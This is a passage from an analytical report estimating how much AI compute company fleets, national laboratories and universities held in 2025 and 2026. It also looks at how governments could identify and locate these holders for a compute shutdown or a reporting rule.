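| A100s, at about a third of an H100 each | 8,000 H100e |
| H100s | 25,000 H100e |
| Blackwells | 62,500 H100e |

The GPU count may also be out of date. XTX's published storage has grown from 400 petabytes to 650 and then to more than 1,000, while its GPU figure has stayed at 25,000. A research cluster could need more storage without more chips, but XTX probably bought some GPUs in that time.

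Mistral's French cluster, called Bruno, has been in service since about mid-2026. Its 13,800 GB300s provide about 34,500 H100e. The Air Street Press index lists clusters by owner or operator, so Mistral may operate the chips without owning them. Mistral could fall outside the mid-tier if a government used a longer list of frontier labs.

The next table puts the fleets side by side, leaving out Tesla's growth in 2026.

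| Company | Chips | Compute | In use by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Mostly or entirely Nvidia GPUs | 81,000–120,000 H100e | Yes |
| Mistral | 13,800 GB300s | 34,500 H100e | No |
| XTX Markets | More than 25,000 GPUs of unknown type | 8,000–62,500 H100e | Yes |
| Eli Lilly | 1,016 Blackwell Ultras | 2,500 H100e | No |
| Recursion | 504 H100s | 504 H100e | Yes |

The three fleets already in use at the end of 2025 had between 90,000 and 183,000 H100e, or less than 1 percent of the world total. They are not a representative sample, because companies with smaller clusters have much less reason to publicise them. Lilly and Recursion both publicised their clusters as the largest in their industry, and XTX says it has more computing resources than any other trading firm.

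### Owning chips and renting them

A company can do large amounts of AI work without owning a fleet of GPUs. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, has a $6 billion contract with CoreWeave. At $3 an hour for each Blackwell GPU, the contract would buy 2 billion GPU-hours. Spread over five years, the average length of CoreWeave's new contracts, that is about 46,000 GPUs running around the clock, or 114,000 H100e. At $6 an hour, it would be half as many.

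Jane Street may rent about as much compute from CoreWeave as Tesla owned in September 2025. CoreWeave's total already includes those rented chips, and an order to shut down corporate fleets would not affect them.

A company can own its chips but house them in someone else's building. A-Team Insight reports that XTX has run its research from a supercomputer in Iceland, and describes the firm's plan to build its own facilities as a break with the industry's reliance on outside providers. The TRADE's *XTX Markets to make €1 billion investment in Finnish data centre project* reports that XTX will house its computing in a large data centre of its own for the first time at the Finnish site.

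XTX plans five data centres in Kajaani, Finland, and expected to finish the first in 2026. The first has 22.5 MW of IT power, enough for about 10,800 B200s, or 27,000 H100e. It could not power 25,000 H100s, which would need about 37 MW, so XTX may need to keep using the Icelandic site for some time. If all five data centres were the same size, they could power about 135,000 H100e of Blackwell chips, more than Tesla had in 2025.

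Leasing makes ownership harder to establish. A company might lease its servers from a bank or an equipment maker, which then legally owns machines it never operates. For a shutdown, it makes sense to count these chips as part of the company's fleet, because the company can turn them off.

### An estimate from above

One way to estimate the size of the whole group is to subtract figures for diverted chips, neoclouds and public research from the residual of 3.4 million H100e.

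The table below uses both ends of Epoch AI's range for diverted chips, and puts neoclouds at half of the residual.

Air Street Press's index of GPU clusters allows a rough estimate of the compute held by public research. It lists about 461,000 Hopper GPUs in service. Five private owners, xAI, Tesla, Meta, CoreWeave and Voltage Park, have about 381,000 of these in their largest listed clusters. The other Hopper clusters have about 80,000, including 23,536 in the German supercomputer JUPITER. The index also lists about 41,000 older A100s, which add roughly 13,000 H100e. Because it covers only Nvidia chips and probably misses many small university clusters, a range of 0.1 to 0.2 million H100e for public research seems reasonable.

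| | Low case, million H100e | High case, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Diverted chips | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Neoclouds | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Public research | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| **Left for company fleets** | **−0.1** | **1.3** |

Tesla alone had at least 81,000 H100e, so the low case is impossible and at least one of the subtractions in it must be too large. The three fleets that existed at the end of 2025 give a better minimum. Three companies are unlikely to have owned most of the world's corporate compute, so the total could not plausibly be much below 0.2 million H100e.

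A middle estimate is that company fleets hold about 0.6 million H100e, or 3 percent of the world's AI compute. This assumes that neoclouds own 60 percent of the residual, that 0.6 million H100e went to China, and that public research has 0.15 million. The figure for China comes from the lower half of Epoch AI's range, which is better supported. The 60 percent is a guess that fits Epoch AI's view that neoclouds may own a majority. Raising it to 70 percent would cut the estimate by more than half.

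The high case could also be too low. Epoch AI thinks most of the diverted chips passed through server assemblers or small cloud companies in Asia. If the neocloud figure already includes some of these chips, the table subtracts them twice. Removing the separate line for diverted chips would raise the maximum to 1.6 million. If the hyperscalers' share of world compute is two-thirds instead of 71 percent, the residual is about 0.9 million H100e larger, and some of that could belong to companies.

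The method is weak because it subtracts several larger numbers to get a small one, and all these uncertainties affect the result. It does show that company fleets are probably much smaller than the neoclouds' total, which includes CoreWeave.

### An estimate from server sales

The other approach starts with the servers that companies buy. Dell, HPE and Supermicro buy GPUs from Nvidia, build them into servers and sell them on. The market research firm IDC divides spending on AI hardware between cloud and on-premises use. Combining the two would give an estimate of company fleets:

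on-premises compute = AI server sales × on-premises share ÷ price per GPU × H100e per GPU

At about $50,000 per Blackwell GPU including networking, $10 billion of servers would contain 200,000 GPUs, or 500,000 H100e, so the estimate depends heavily on the on-premises share. The same makers also supply neoclouds, whose orders can be very large. Mistaking one $10 billion neocloud order for corporate demand would add 500,000 H100e to the estimate for companies, nearly doubling the middle figure of 0.6 million.

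For this reason, the three makers' total AI server sales greatly overstate what companies own. IDC's split should remove much of the error, but it applies to the whole market, and each maker's mix of customers may differ. A maker that won several neocloud contracts in one year could have a much lower on-premises share than the market average. The on-premises category also includes buyers other than companies, such as universities that buy servers for their own machine rooms.

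Some servers may not stay with their first buyers. In 2026, for example, the US indicted several Supermicro employees over Nvidia servers shipped to China. In a server maker's accounts, such a sale could look like any other order from an Asian company.

An estimate based only on the AI server sales of Dell, HPE and Supermicro could also omit two of the five fleets in the table above, LillyPod and BioHive-2. Both consist of DGX systems, Nvidia's own brand of server. These omissions are probably much smaller than the neocloud orders that push the estimate up.

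Sales totals alone therefore give only a loose upper bound on the compute these companies own, and the named fleets give a lower bound. It is more useful to work backwards from a given amount of compute to what companies would have had to spend to own it. Blackwells cost about $20,000 per H100e, and Hoppers perhaps $35,000.

| Company fleets at the end of 2025 | Cost if all Blackwell | Cost if all Hopper |
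|---|---|---|
| 0.2 million H100e | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| 0.6 million H100e | $12 billion | $21 billion |
| 1.3 million H100e | $26 billion | $46 billion |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue from customers outside its Hyperscale category was about $150 billion over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Company fleets of 0.6 million H100e would account for roughly 8 to 14 percent of that, and fleets of 1.3 million for 17 to 31 percent. The comparison is rough because server prices include the server makers' own parts and profit. But the $150 billion also includes sales to neoclouds, sovereign projects, xAI and probably some Chinese buyers, so it would be surprising if companies' own clusters made up almost a third.

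The best estimate for the end of 2025 is still 0.2 to 1.3 million H100e, with the lower half of that range somewhat more likely. If governments cut compute by 90 percent and exempted nobody else, even the top of the range would fit within the remaining 10 percent. The group's compute has almost certainly grown since, as Tesla more than doubled the power of its Texas clusters in the first half of 2026. Its share of the world total may not have risen, because other owners were also expanding quickly.

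### Why these fleets are hard to list

Company fleets are the hardest part of the mid-tier to list because the compute is probably spread over very many owners. The middle estimate of 0.6 million H100e equals about 240 clusters the size of LillyPod, or 75,000 servers with eight H100s each. The real mixture must lie between those extremes, so there could be hundreds of owners or tens of thousands.

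Small buyers rarely deal with Nvidia directly. An insurance company might order two servers from a local reseller, which orders them from a distributor, which orders them from Dell. Nvidia knows that it sold the GPUs to Dell, and Dell may know only the distributor. Nvidia can probably estimate who its final customers are much more accurately when they buy 50,000 GPUs than when they buy 16. A government would need records from every firm in the chain to find the insurance company.

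Buildings are also of little help in finding these clusters. LillyPod needs only about 2.3 MW of IT power, and Lilly planned to house it in existing facilities. A single eight-GPU H100 server draws about 12 kW and fits in an ordinary server room. LillyPod took only four months to assemble, so a government that took an inventory once a year could miss it until the next one.

Many companies put their servers in shared data centres, where dozens of customers rent space and power. The landlord knows how much electricity each customer uses, but not necessarily whether it goes to AI chips or to ordinary servers. A customer's office address may not show where its servers are. XTX has offices in cities including London, New York and Singapore, but searching them would not have revealed its supercomputer in Iceland.

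Companies have no general duty to disclose how many AI chips they own. A listed company must publish its capital spending, but the figures seldom identify the chips bought. Tesla spent $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as in the previous quarter, and the total covers factories, batteries and robots as well as computers. Tesla publishes its training capacity voluntarily, and can change the unit it uses or stop publishing at any time. Private companies publish even less. A reporting rule for large clusters could cover Tesla but miss most of the other companies that run their own clusters.

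Sales records would become less complete if large companies began making their own chips. Tesla is developing a training chip called Dojo 3 and plans a research chip factory on its Texas site. Chips from that factory could go into a Tesla data centre without a sale that Nvidia, Dell or a reseller would record.

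## National laboratories and universities

Public research machines are easier to count than company fleets, because governments announce them and a public ranking lists many. National laboratories and universities together had roughly 200,000 to 400,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or 1 to 2 percent of the world's AI compute. CoreWeave alone owned two to four times as much. The public total could double or triple once the machines now on order are running, though companies may own part of the largest ones.

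### JUPITER

JUPITER is Europe's fastest supercomputer. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre operates it on the campus of Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, according to TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers twice a year. EuroHPC, a supercomputing partnership between the EU and European governments, owns the machine. The EU, the German government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid for it.

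The European supercomputer Jupiter opened in September 2025, according to ITdaily's *European Supercomputer Jupiter Ranks Fourth in Top 500 List*. In November 2025 it became the first European system to reach one exaflop, a billion billion calculations per second, on the Top500 ranking's official test, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). It was still running in November 2026, when it ranked fifth. Researchers apply for time on it with a project proposal, whereas cloud customers pay for access.

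JUPITER has 23,536 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, each of which combines a CPU with a Hopper GPU. The GPU has the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so JUPITER provides about 23,500 H100e. That is 0.12 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and slightly less than the average CoreWeave data centre has.

JUPITER drew 15.8 MW during the official test, or 671 watts per chip. The figure for CoreWeave's Hopper clusters is more than twice as high per GPU, partly because CoreWeave reports the capacity of its sites, while TOP500 records what a machine draws during a test. Applying CoreWeave's ratio to JUPITER's power draw would underestimate its chip count at fewer than 11,000.

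### Solstice and Equinox

In October 2025, Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory near Chicago, announced two AI supercomputers in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox is to have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs and Solstice 100,000, according to *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, from the laboratory's computing centre, ALCF. At 2.5 H100e per GPU, the pair would provide 275,000 H100e, nearly twelve times as much as JUPITER.

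Neither Argonne machine seems to have been running by late November 2026. The partners first expected the smaller one in the first half of the year, Marshall (2025) reported in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*. Both belong to the Genesis Mission, the US government's programme for using AI in science. The programme's first supercomputer to go live was Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, according to Amir (2026) in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Argonne National Laboratory's undated page *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes the two Argonne machines as "in the planning stages", and ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, also undated, puts them in the early stages of development.

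Solstice's ownership is less clear than JUPITER's. ALCF describes "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry" but does not name the owner of the chips. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* reports that Solstice will include industry "investments and use cases", so private partners will probably help pay for it and use some of it. Oracle's chief executive also described the project as drawing on the company's cloud. Oracle could therefore own the chips and reserve part of their time for the government, or the government could own them and let companies use them.

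| | JUPITER | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | EuroHPC | Not named | Not named |
| Funders | EU, Germany, North Rhine-Westphalia | US government and industry | US government and industry |
| Chips | 23,536 GH200s | 10,000 Blackwells | 100,000 Blackwells |
| Compute | 23,500 H100e | 25,000 H100e | 250,000 H100e |
| Status in late 2026 | Running | Apparently not running | Apparently not running |
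| Users | Researchers with approved projects | Government and other scientists | Government and other scientists, probably companies too |

Oracle also agreed to give the department's researchers immediate access to Hopper and Blackwell chips in its own cloud. A cut that shut Oracle down would stop their work there, even if it exempted every national laboratory.

### Counting chips in the TOP500

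The TOP500 list gives each machine's speed, location and type of chip, but not its number of GPUs. It does give a number of "cores", which adds the cores in ordinary processors to the equivalent units in GPUs, as The Next Platform (2025) explains. A GH200 has 72 processor cores and 132 GPU units, so JUPITER's entry can be converted as follows:

4,801,344 cores ÷ (72 + 132) = 23,536 chips

This matches the published count exactly. The same method works for other machines in the June 2026 list by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) if the layout of their servers is known.

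AMD's MI300A counts as about 1 H100e, Intel's Data Center GPU Max as about 0.84, Nvidia's A100 as 0.32 and AMD's older MI250X as 0.19. The table covers the public machines with AI chips among the top 20 in June, and three that joined the list in November. Speeds are in petaflops, or thousandths of an exaflop.

| Machine | Site | TOP500 speed | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Argonne, US | 1,012 | 63,744 Intel Max | 54,000 |
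| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US | 1,809 | 45,000 MI300A | 45,000 |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany | 1,000 | 23,536 GH200 | 23,500 |
| Lux (new) | Oak Ridge, US | 217–241 | About 4,500 MI355X | 11,000 |
| Alps | Lugano, Switzerland | 435 | 10,400 GH200 | 10,400 |
| Horizon (new) | University of Texas, US | 132 | 4,000 Blackwell | 10,000 |
| Hangang (new) | KISTI, South Korea | 343 | About 8,200 GH200 | 8,200 |
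| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | 1,353 | 38,416 MI250X | 7,400 |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, UK | 217 | 5,040 GH200 | 5,000 |
| Tuolumne | Lawrence Livermore, US | 208 | 4,608 MI300A | 4,600 |
| MareNostrum 5 | Barcelona, Spain | 175 | 4,480 H100 | 4,500 |
| Leonardo | Bologna, Italy | 241 | 13,824 A100 | 4,400 |
| ABCI 3.0 | Kashiwa, Japan | 145 | 3,328 H200 | 3,300 |
| LUMI | Kajaani, Finland | 380 | 11,664 MI250X | 2,300 |
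| **Total** | | | | **194,000** |

The chip counts for two of the new machines, Hangang and Lux, are estimates. 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, gives Hangang's speed, which implies about 8,200 chips if each performs as well as those in Alps. Lux is the least certain entry. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reports that it ranked 14th with AMD's MI355X chips, so its speed should lie between those of Leonardo and Isambard-AI. This gives an estimate of 4,500 chips if Lux reached about the same fraction of its theoretical speed as El Capitan.

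Without the three newcomers, the total is about 164,000 H100e, or 0.8 percent of the world stock at the end of 2025. Aurora accounts for a third of that total, but it uses Intel chips, which Epoch AI's figure for the world stock does not cover.

El Capitan and Tuolumne, which make up about a quarter of the compute in the table, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons. An exemption for "national laboratories" would therefore cover weapons research as well as climate modeling. Buterin wants to avoid this kind of military exemption.

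### Why the fastest supercomputer has no AI compute

The TOP500 ranks machines by High-Performance Linpack, a test of how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. Physical simulations often need that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI work rarely needs it, so AI chip designers increasingly use the space for 8-bit or even 4-bit arithmetic instead.

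LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, has been the world's fastest supercomputer since June 2026. Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026) reports that it uses only conventional processors rather than the GPUs common in AI. It can run AI models, but counts as zero H100e here because it has no specialised AI chips.

TOP500 also publishes results from a mixed-precision test, in which machines do most of the same calculation with fewer digits and then correct the result. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) gives the November results for the three US machines below. LineShine's mixed-precision result is from June.

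| Machine | 64-bit test, exaflops | Mixed-precision test, exaflops | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.20 | 7.9 | 3.6× |
| El Capitan | 1.81 | 16.7 | 9.2× |
| Frontier | 1.35 | 11.4 | 8.4× |
| Aurora | 1.01 | 11.6 | 11.5× |

LineShine falls from first place to fourth, and Aurora overtakes Frontier. Counting in H100e widens the gap between Aurora and Frontier much further, because Frontier's MI250X chips run no faster at precisions below 16 bits. If the conversion used 16-bit speeds, Frontier would have about 15,000 H100e instead of 7,400.

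Newer chips can score lower on the TOP500 test. Horizon's Blackwell GPUs average 33 trillion calculations per second each, compared with 42 trillion for JUPITER's older Hoppers, although a Blackwell has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. Horizon ranked 24th in November, yet it has more AI compute than Frontier, which ranked third. Using TOP500 scores to estimate each machine's share of AI compute would therefore overstate the share held by older scientific machines and understate the share held by the newest AI systems.

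### What the list leaves out

Entry to the ranking is voluntary. According to The Next Platform, China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois boycott it, though they may run the test when they install a machine. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, names two missing Chinese machines, OceanLight in Qingdao, with a theoretical peak of about 1.5 exaflops, and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, with a peak of 2.05 exaflops. The Chinese boycott is no longer complete, since LineShine appears in the ranking. The missing machines may add little AI compute, since OceanLight also runs on Chinese-designed processors rather than GPUs.

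Cloud companies rarely submit their AI clusters to the list. Nebius has one machine in the top 20, with 4,992 H200s by the same core calculation, or about 3 percent of the compute it probably owned at the end of 2025. Microsoft's Eagle has 14,400 H100s, a tiny part of the company's fleet. But Morgan complains that cloud providers and telecoms companies, mainly in China, fill many places on the list with machines that do no real scientific computing.

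The list is also becoming a poorer guide to new hardware. Only 27 systems joined it in November 2026, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes this to AI data centres taking the new equipment.

The TOP500 can, however, be informative about companies' own fleets. The Italian oil company Eni has two machines in the top ten, with about 16,000 H100e between them. About 14,000 of that was added in 2026. ExxonMobil has another machine in the top ten, with nearly 4,000 H100e. Together, Eni's two machines have more than six times the compute of Eli Lilly's LillyPod.

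Some entries are hard to classify as public or private. The machine ranked 20th in June bears the initials of NIPA, a South Korean government agency, but its listed web address belongs to a company, NHN Cloud. If it has the same speed per chip as Horizon, it has roughly 4,200 Blackwells, or about 10,000 H100e. The table of public machines excludes it.

### What universities have

Horizon, Isambard-AI and Leonardo are the clearest examples of large academic clusters, although all three serve many institutions.

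- Horizon has 4,000 Blackwell GPUs at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, part of the University of Texas at Austin. The US National Science Foundation funds it, and it opened to early users in November 2026, according to Yarbrough (2026), in *Horizon Opens to Early Users*. Researchers from across the US can use it.
- Isambard-AI has 5,040 GH200s in its TOP500 entry. The University of Bristol hosts it as a national facility for AI research.
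- Leonardo has 13,824 A100s in Bologna. It belongs to EuroHPC, and CINECA, a consortium of Italian universities and public bodies, runs it. Its chips are older, so it has less AI compute than either of the others.

With Horizon, the Texas centre has nearly 5,500 GPUs, which Yarbrough describes as the highest concentration of computing power at any US university. Most other US campuses have far less. Measured in H100e, Horizon's phase of 4,000 GPUs would have less than half the computing power of an average CoreWeave site.

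Research papers give a rough idea of the chips that scientists can actually get. Air Street Press counts how often open AI papers mention particular hardware, and projects these totals for the whole of 2026:

| Hardware | Mentions projected for 2026 | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 15,327 | +0.4% |
| H100 and H200 | 9,823 | +111% |
| RTX 4090 | 6,557 | +9% |
| Blackwell data-centre GPUs | 902 | About 4.5 times as many |

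Researchers mention the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, two-thirds as often as the H100 and H200 together, and seven times as often as Blackwell data-centre chips. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, is still the most mentioned of the four.

These figures include company papers and count mentions rather than chips, so a paper that used one RTX 4090 can carry as much weight as one that used a thousand H100s. Large AI developers publish less of their best work, which probably makes academic hardware more prominent in the data. Even so, a good deal of published AI research evidently runs on consumer cards, which a cut would not affect.

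Many universities also have clusters of data-centre GPUs that are not on any international list, though some may be large enough to qualify. The slowest machine on the November list reached 2.857 petaflops, which about 67 Hopper GPUs could match at JUPITER's speed per chip. A university with 500 H100s could easily make the list if it ran the test and submitted the result, but many universities probably see no reason to spend the time.

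### Shared national pools

Scientists often use public compute that their own institution does not hold. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers access to government-funded supercomputers and to cloud services that companies contribute. The UK's AI Research Resource works similarly and includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer.

The Department of Energy is building the American Science Cloud to connect its laboratories' computers, data and instruments. Argonne already runs language models as a service on its machines, so scientists elsewhere can query them without an allocation of GPUs.

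A pool of this kind mostly changes who can use the chips, so adding its capacity to that of the supercomputers behind it would count the same chips twice. A pool also makes universities more dependent on a few sites, so switching off Isambard-AI would affect research groups across Britain. An exemption for universities would not protect a NAIRR project that runs in a company's cloud.

### The sector's total

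The table covers only part of the sector. The 500 systems on the November list have a combined speed of 19.57 exaflops, according to 翁, and those in the table account for 7.7. LineShine and Japan's Fugaku, neither of which has GPUs, add 2.6. The company and cloud machines in June's top 20, along with the NIPA system, add about 2.3. The remaining exaflops, roughly 7, are spread over nearly 480 smaller systems, which include public clusters with GPUs, company machines and conventional computers.

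The estimate below assumes that a quarter, a half or three-quarters of this remainder is public GPU capacity, and converts it at JUPITER's ratio of 23,500 H100e per exaflop. The capacity of clusters outside the list is a guess: 200 institutions averaging 100 H100e in the low case, 300 averaging 200 in the middle case, and 500 averaging 300 in the high case. At about $35,000 per H100, a cluster of 200 would cost $7 million, which seems plausible for a large research university but not for a typical one.

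| End of 2025 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public machines in the table | 164,000 | 164,000 | 164,000 |
| Smaller public machines on the list | 40,000 | 80,000 | 125,000 |
| Clusters outside the list | 20,000 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| **Total H100e** | **224,000** | **304,000** | **439,000** |
| **Share of a 20 million world stock** | **1.1%** | **1.5%** | **2.2%** |

The guess about unlisted clusters affects the estimate most. If 500 institutions averaged 1,000 H100e each, they would add 500,000 H100e, but a cluster of that average size would cost $35 million, and few universities spend that much. The world stock is also uncertain. 翁 cites an Epoch AI figure of more than 15 million H100e. If the stock were exactly 15 million, the middle estimate would be 2 percent of it.

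This total is higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 million H100e used earlier to estimate company fleets, because the earlier figure came from an index that covers only Nvidia chips. Without Aurora, which is not in the world stock, the middle estimate is 250,000 H100e. Subtracting 250,000 instead of 150,000 from the residual would lower the middle estimate for company fleets from 0.6 to 0.5 million, which is well within its range.

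At the end of 2025, public research had about twice as much compute as Nebius and a little over a third as much as CoreWeave. Lux, Horizon and Hangang bring the middle estimate for public research to about 333,000 H100e in November 2026. The gap with CoreWeave has widened, since CoreWeave had reached 1.5 to 1.7 million H100e by September, four or five times as much. Public research has probably fallen to about 1 percent of the world's AI compute, since Nvidia alone sold around 13 million H100e in the nine months to October.

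### Machines on order

Governments plan to add much more compute. The Argonne machines would provide 275,000 H100e, nearly as much as the whole sector had at the end of 2025. Lux is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Department of Energy. Los Alamos National Laboratory also plans two machines, Mission and Vision, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to the Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026).

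*NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips are going into 35 new supercomputers across 23 European countries, with up to 800 exaflops of AI compute. That figure is difficult to convert to H100e because an "AI exaflop" can refer to different kinds of arithmetic. The Texas centre rates Horizon's 4,000 GPUs at 20 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic and 80 in 4-bit. At those rates, 800 exaflops would take 160,000 Blackwells (400,000 H100e) if the figure is 16-bit, but only 40,000 (100,000 H100e) if it is 4-bit. The 4-bit reading seems more likely for a marketing total, since it gives more exaflops per chip.

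| | H100e |
|---|---|
| Public research in November 2026, middle estimate | 333,000 |
| Solstice and Equinox | 275,000 |
| New European machines | 100,000–400,000 |
| Mission, Vision and the second AMD machine | No chip counts |
| **Total with chip estimates** | **708,000–1,008,000** |

The planned machines would give public research about as much compute as CoreWeave had at the end of 2025, but well below CoreWeave's total in late 2026. Some of the European systems may belong to companies, and laboratories will retire older machines as the new ones arrive. If Oracle owns Solstice and Equinox, their chips belong in a hyperscaler's total, and public research would have only about 430,000 to 730,000 H100e.

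## How easily each kind of holder could be found

Anyone can find out online who owns JUPITER, how many chips it has and which campus it is on. An outsider would probably discover none of this about two GPU servers owned by an insurance company. Most mid-tier holders fall between these two cases.

Governments can learn more than the public because they can demand records from chip makers, lenders and electricity companies, but they may not already have the information. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, had no information on where Nvidia's advanced chips were, according to the technology news site TechSpot.

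### Three degrees of identification

Investigators can know three things about a holder:

- its name, meaning that they know a particular organisation owns AI chips
- the amount of compute it owns, to within about a quarter
- the location, meaning the addresses where most of the chips run

A government needs a holder's name to send it a shutdown order, the amount of compute it holds to work out what the order would achieve, and the location of the machines to check that they are off. It may learn the location first, since a satellite image can reveal a large data centre long before outsiders know whose chips are inside.

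The table shows how much public sources revealed about each kind of holder in late 2026. "Partly" means the information covers some of the owners in a group or some of an owner's chips.

| Kind of holder | Name | Amount | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large Chinese technology companies | Yes | No | Partly |
| CoreWeave | Yes | Yes | Partly |
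| Other listed neoclouds, such as Nebius | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Private neoclouds | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Tesla | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Other company fleets | Partly | No | No |
| National laboratories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large shared university machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other university clusters | Yes | No | Partly |
| Owners of chips diverted to China | No | No | No |

Hyperscalers are rated only "partly" for location because Epoch AI's map of large data centres covers a minority of the world's AI compute. Ordinary universities are easier to find than companies of the same size. Any large research university probably has some GPUs, most of which are likely on campus, so the main unknown is how many it has.

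Nebius, Lambda, Voltage Park, Tesla and the large public machines accounted for only about 0.45 million of the 3.4 million H100e in the residual at the end of 2025. The other 2.9 million or so made up nearly 15 percent of the world's AI compute, and most of it belonged to owners whose names or holdings are not public.

### Sales, company and loan records

Nvidia's sales records are the best place to start, because nearly all the mid-tier's compute comes from its chips. But Epoch AI notes that a significant share of Nvidia's hardware passes through server makers and other intermediaries. One uncooperative reseller could prevent investigators from tracing the chips it sold, and Nvidia and these intermediaries may never learn of a later resale. The Megaspeed case suggests that chips can be hard to trace even when investigators know the buyer.

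Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre they were meant for is late. A government could use these lists to identify users as well as owners. But the lists record what a neocloud planned when it placed an order, and they don't cover an insurance company that buys from a reseller. Nvidia's leverage also depends on scarcity, since neoclouds could more easily refuse if they had another supplier.

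Company filings are more reliable than press releases, because listed companies can face penalties for misleading investors. They give good evidence of a company's name and sometimes of its compute, as with CoreWeave and Tesla, but they seldom list all its addresses. Lambda and XTX do not publish comparable accounts. Where a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle owns the chips, the name in the filing may differ from the one on the building.

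Lenders' records can reveal more, as with CoreWeave's loans, which are secured by identifiable chips. In the US, a lender usually files a public notice of its claim, which names the borrower. Searching these notices could reveal neoclouds that have never issued a press release, though not owners that pay cash. However, a notice may describe the collateral as broadly as "all assets", and the lender normally files it in the state where the borrower is registered, often Delaware, regardless of where the chips are.

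### Power connections, satellite images and public tenders

A data centre of 50 MW needs an agreement with the grid operator and often a new substation, so the electricity company knows about it well before the chips arrive. The average CoreWeave site, at about 29 MW, would also be hard to hide from its power supplier. Smaller clusters do not stand out, since LillyPod's 2.3 MW could pass for ordinary industrial demand and 16 H100s need about 24 kW, less than many fast chargers for electric cars draw.

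In a shared building, the electricity account may be in the landlord's name. It is also hard to tell from a meter whether power is going to GPUs or to other equipment that runs day and night, which matters for bitcoin miners that have moved into AI, like IREN.

Satellite images help to find large sites. Analysts can count the cooling units and backup generators around a building, estimate its power from them, and watch construction from month to month. This works best when a whole building serves one purpose. The images would not reveal a cluster on one floor of a shared data centre, and they cannot show who owns the chips in any building.

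Public procurement records often give the holder's name, the amount of compute and its location together. European public bodies must advertise large contracts, and the documents usually describe the equipment and where the supplier must install it. Air Street Press therefore treats its counts for national machines as exact wherever governments have published them, and its counts for large private fleets as estimates. Tenders are less useful for small purchases, private universities and classified machines. They may also not identify the owner of a machine built through a partnership. The owner of Solstice, for example, is still unclear, although its chip count and site have been public since 2025.

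### How much a public list misses

Air Street Press's index lists clusters with a total of 460,904 Hopper GPUs in service on 1 July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024 alone. Even if every GPU in the index had been sold that year, the index would cover only 17 percent of 2024 sales. Some of the GPUs were sold in other years, so the real coverage is lower.

Much of the gap consists of GPUs whose owner and approximate number are public but whose breakdown by cluster is not. Omdia's estimates for the five hyperscalers add up to 1.2 million GPUs in 2024, and Microsoft's 485,000 alone exceed the whole public list. Air Street Press leaves out cloud fleets that the companies have not disclosed. CoreWeave had about 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, but its largest cluster on the list has 42,000.

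The rest of the gap is a better measure of how hard the mid-tier is to see:

| Hopper GPUs | Number |
|---|---|
| Sold in 2024 | 2,700,000 |
| Bought by the five hyperscalers | −1,200,000 |
| Added by CoreWeave | −197,000 |
| In xAI's first large cluster | −200,000 |
| **Sold to everyone else** | **1,100,000** |

The public list has at most about 170,000 Hoppers that belong to everyone else, including those in Tesla's cluster, Voltage Park and JUPITER, which is around 15 percent of the 1.1 million. The comparison is rough, because xAI bought some of its chips after 2024 and some of the 1.1 million may be the weakened Hoppers that Nvidia sold legally in China. But it suggests that public lists omit most of the compute held outside the largest owners.

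### Reporting thresholds

A government could avoid much of this searching by requiring owners to report their chips. The number of owners who had to report would depend mostly on the reporting threshold, which laws and proposals have set at very different levels and in different units.

President Biden's executive order on AI, of October 2023, set the highest. It applied to clusters in a single data centre, joined by a fast network, that could perform 10^20 operations per second. The order did not fix the precision of those operations. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and half as many in 16-bit:

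10^20 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 50,000 H100s in 8-bit, or about 100,000 in 16-bit

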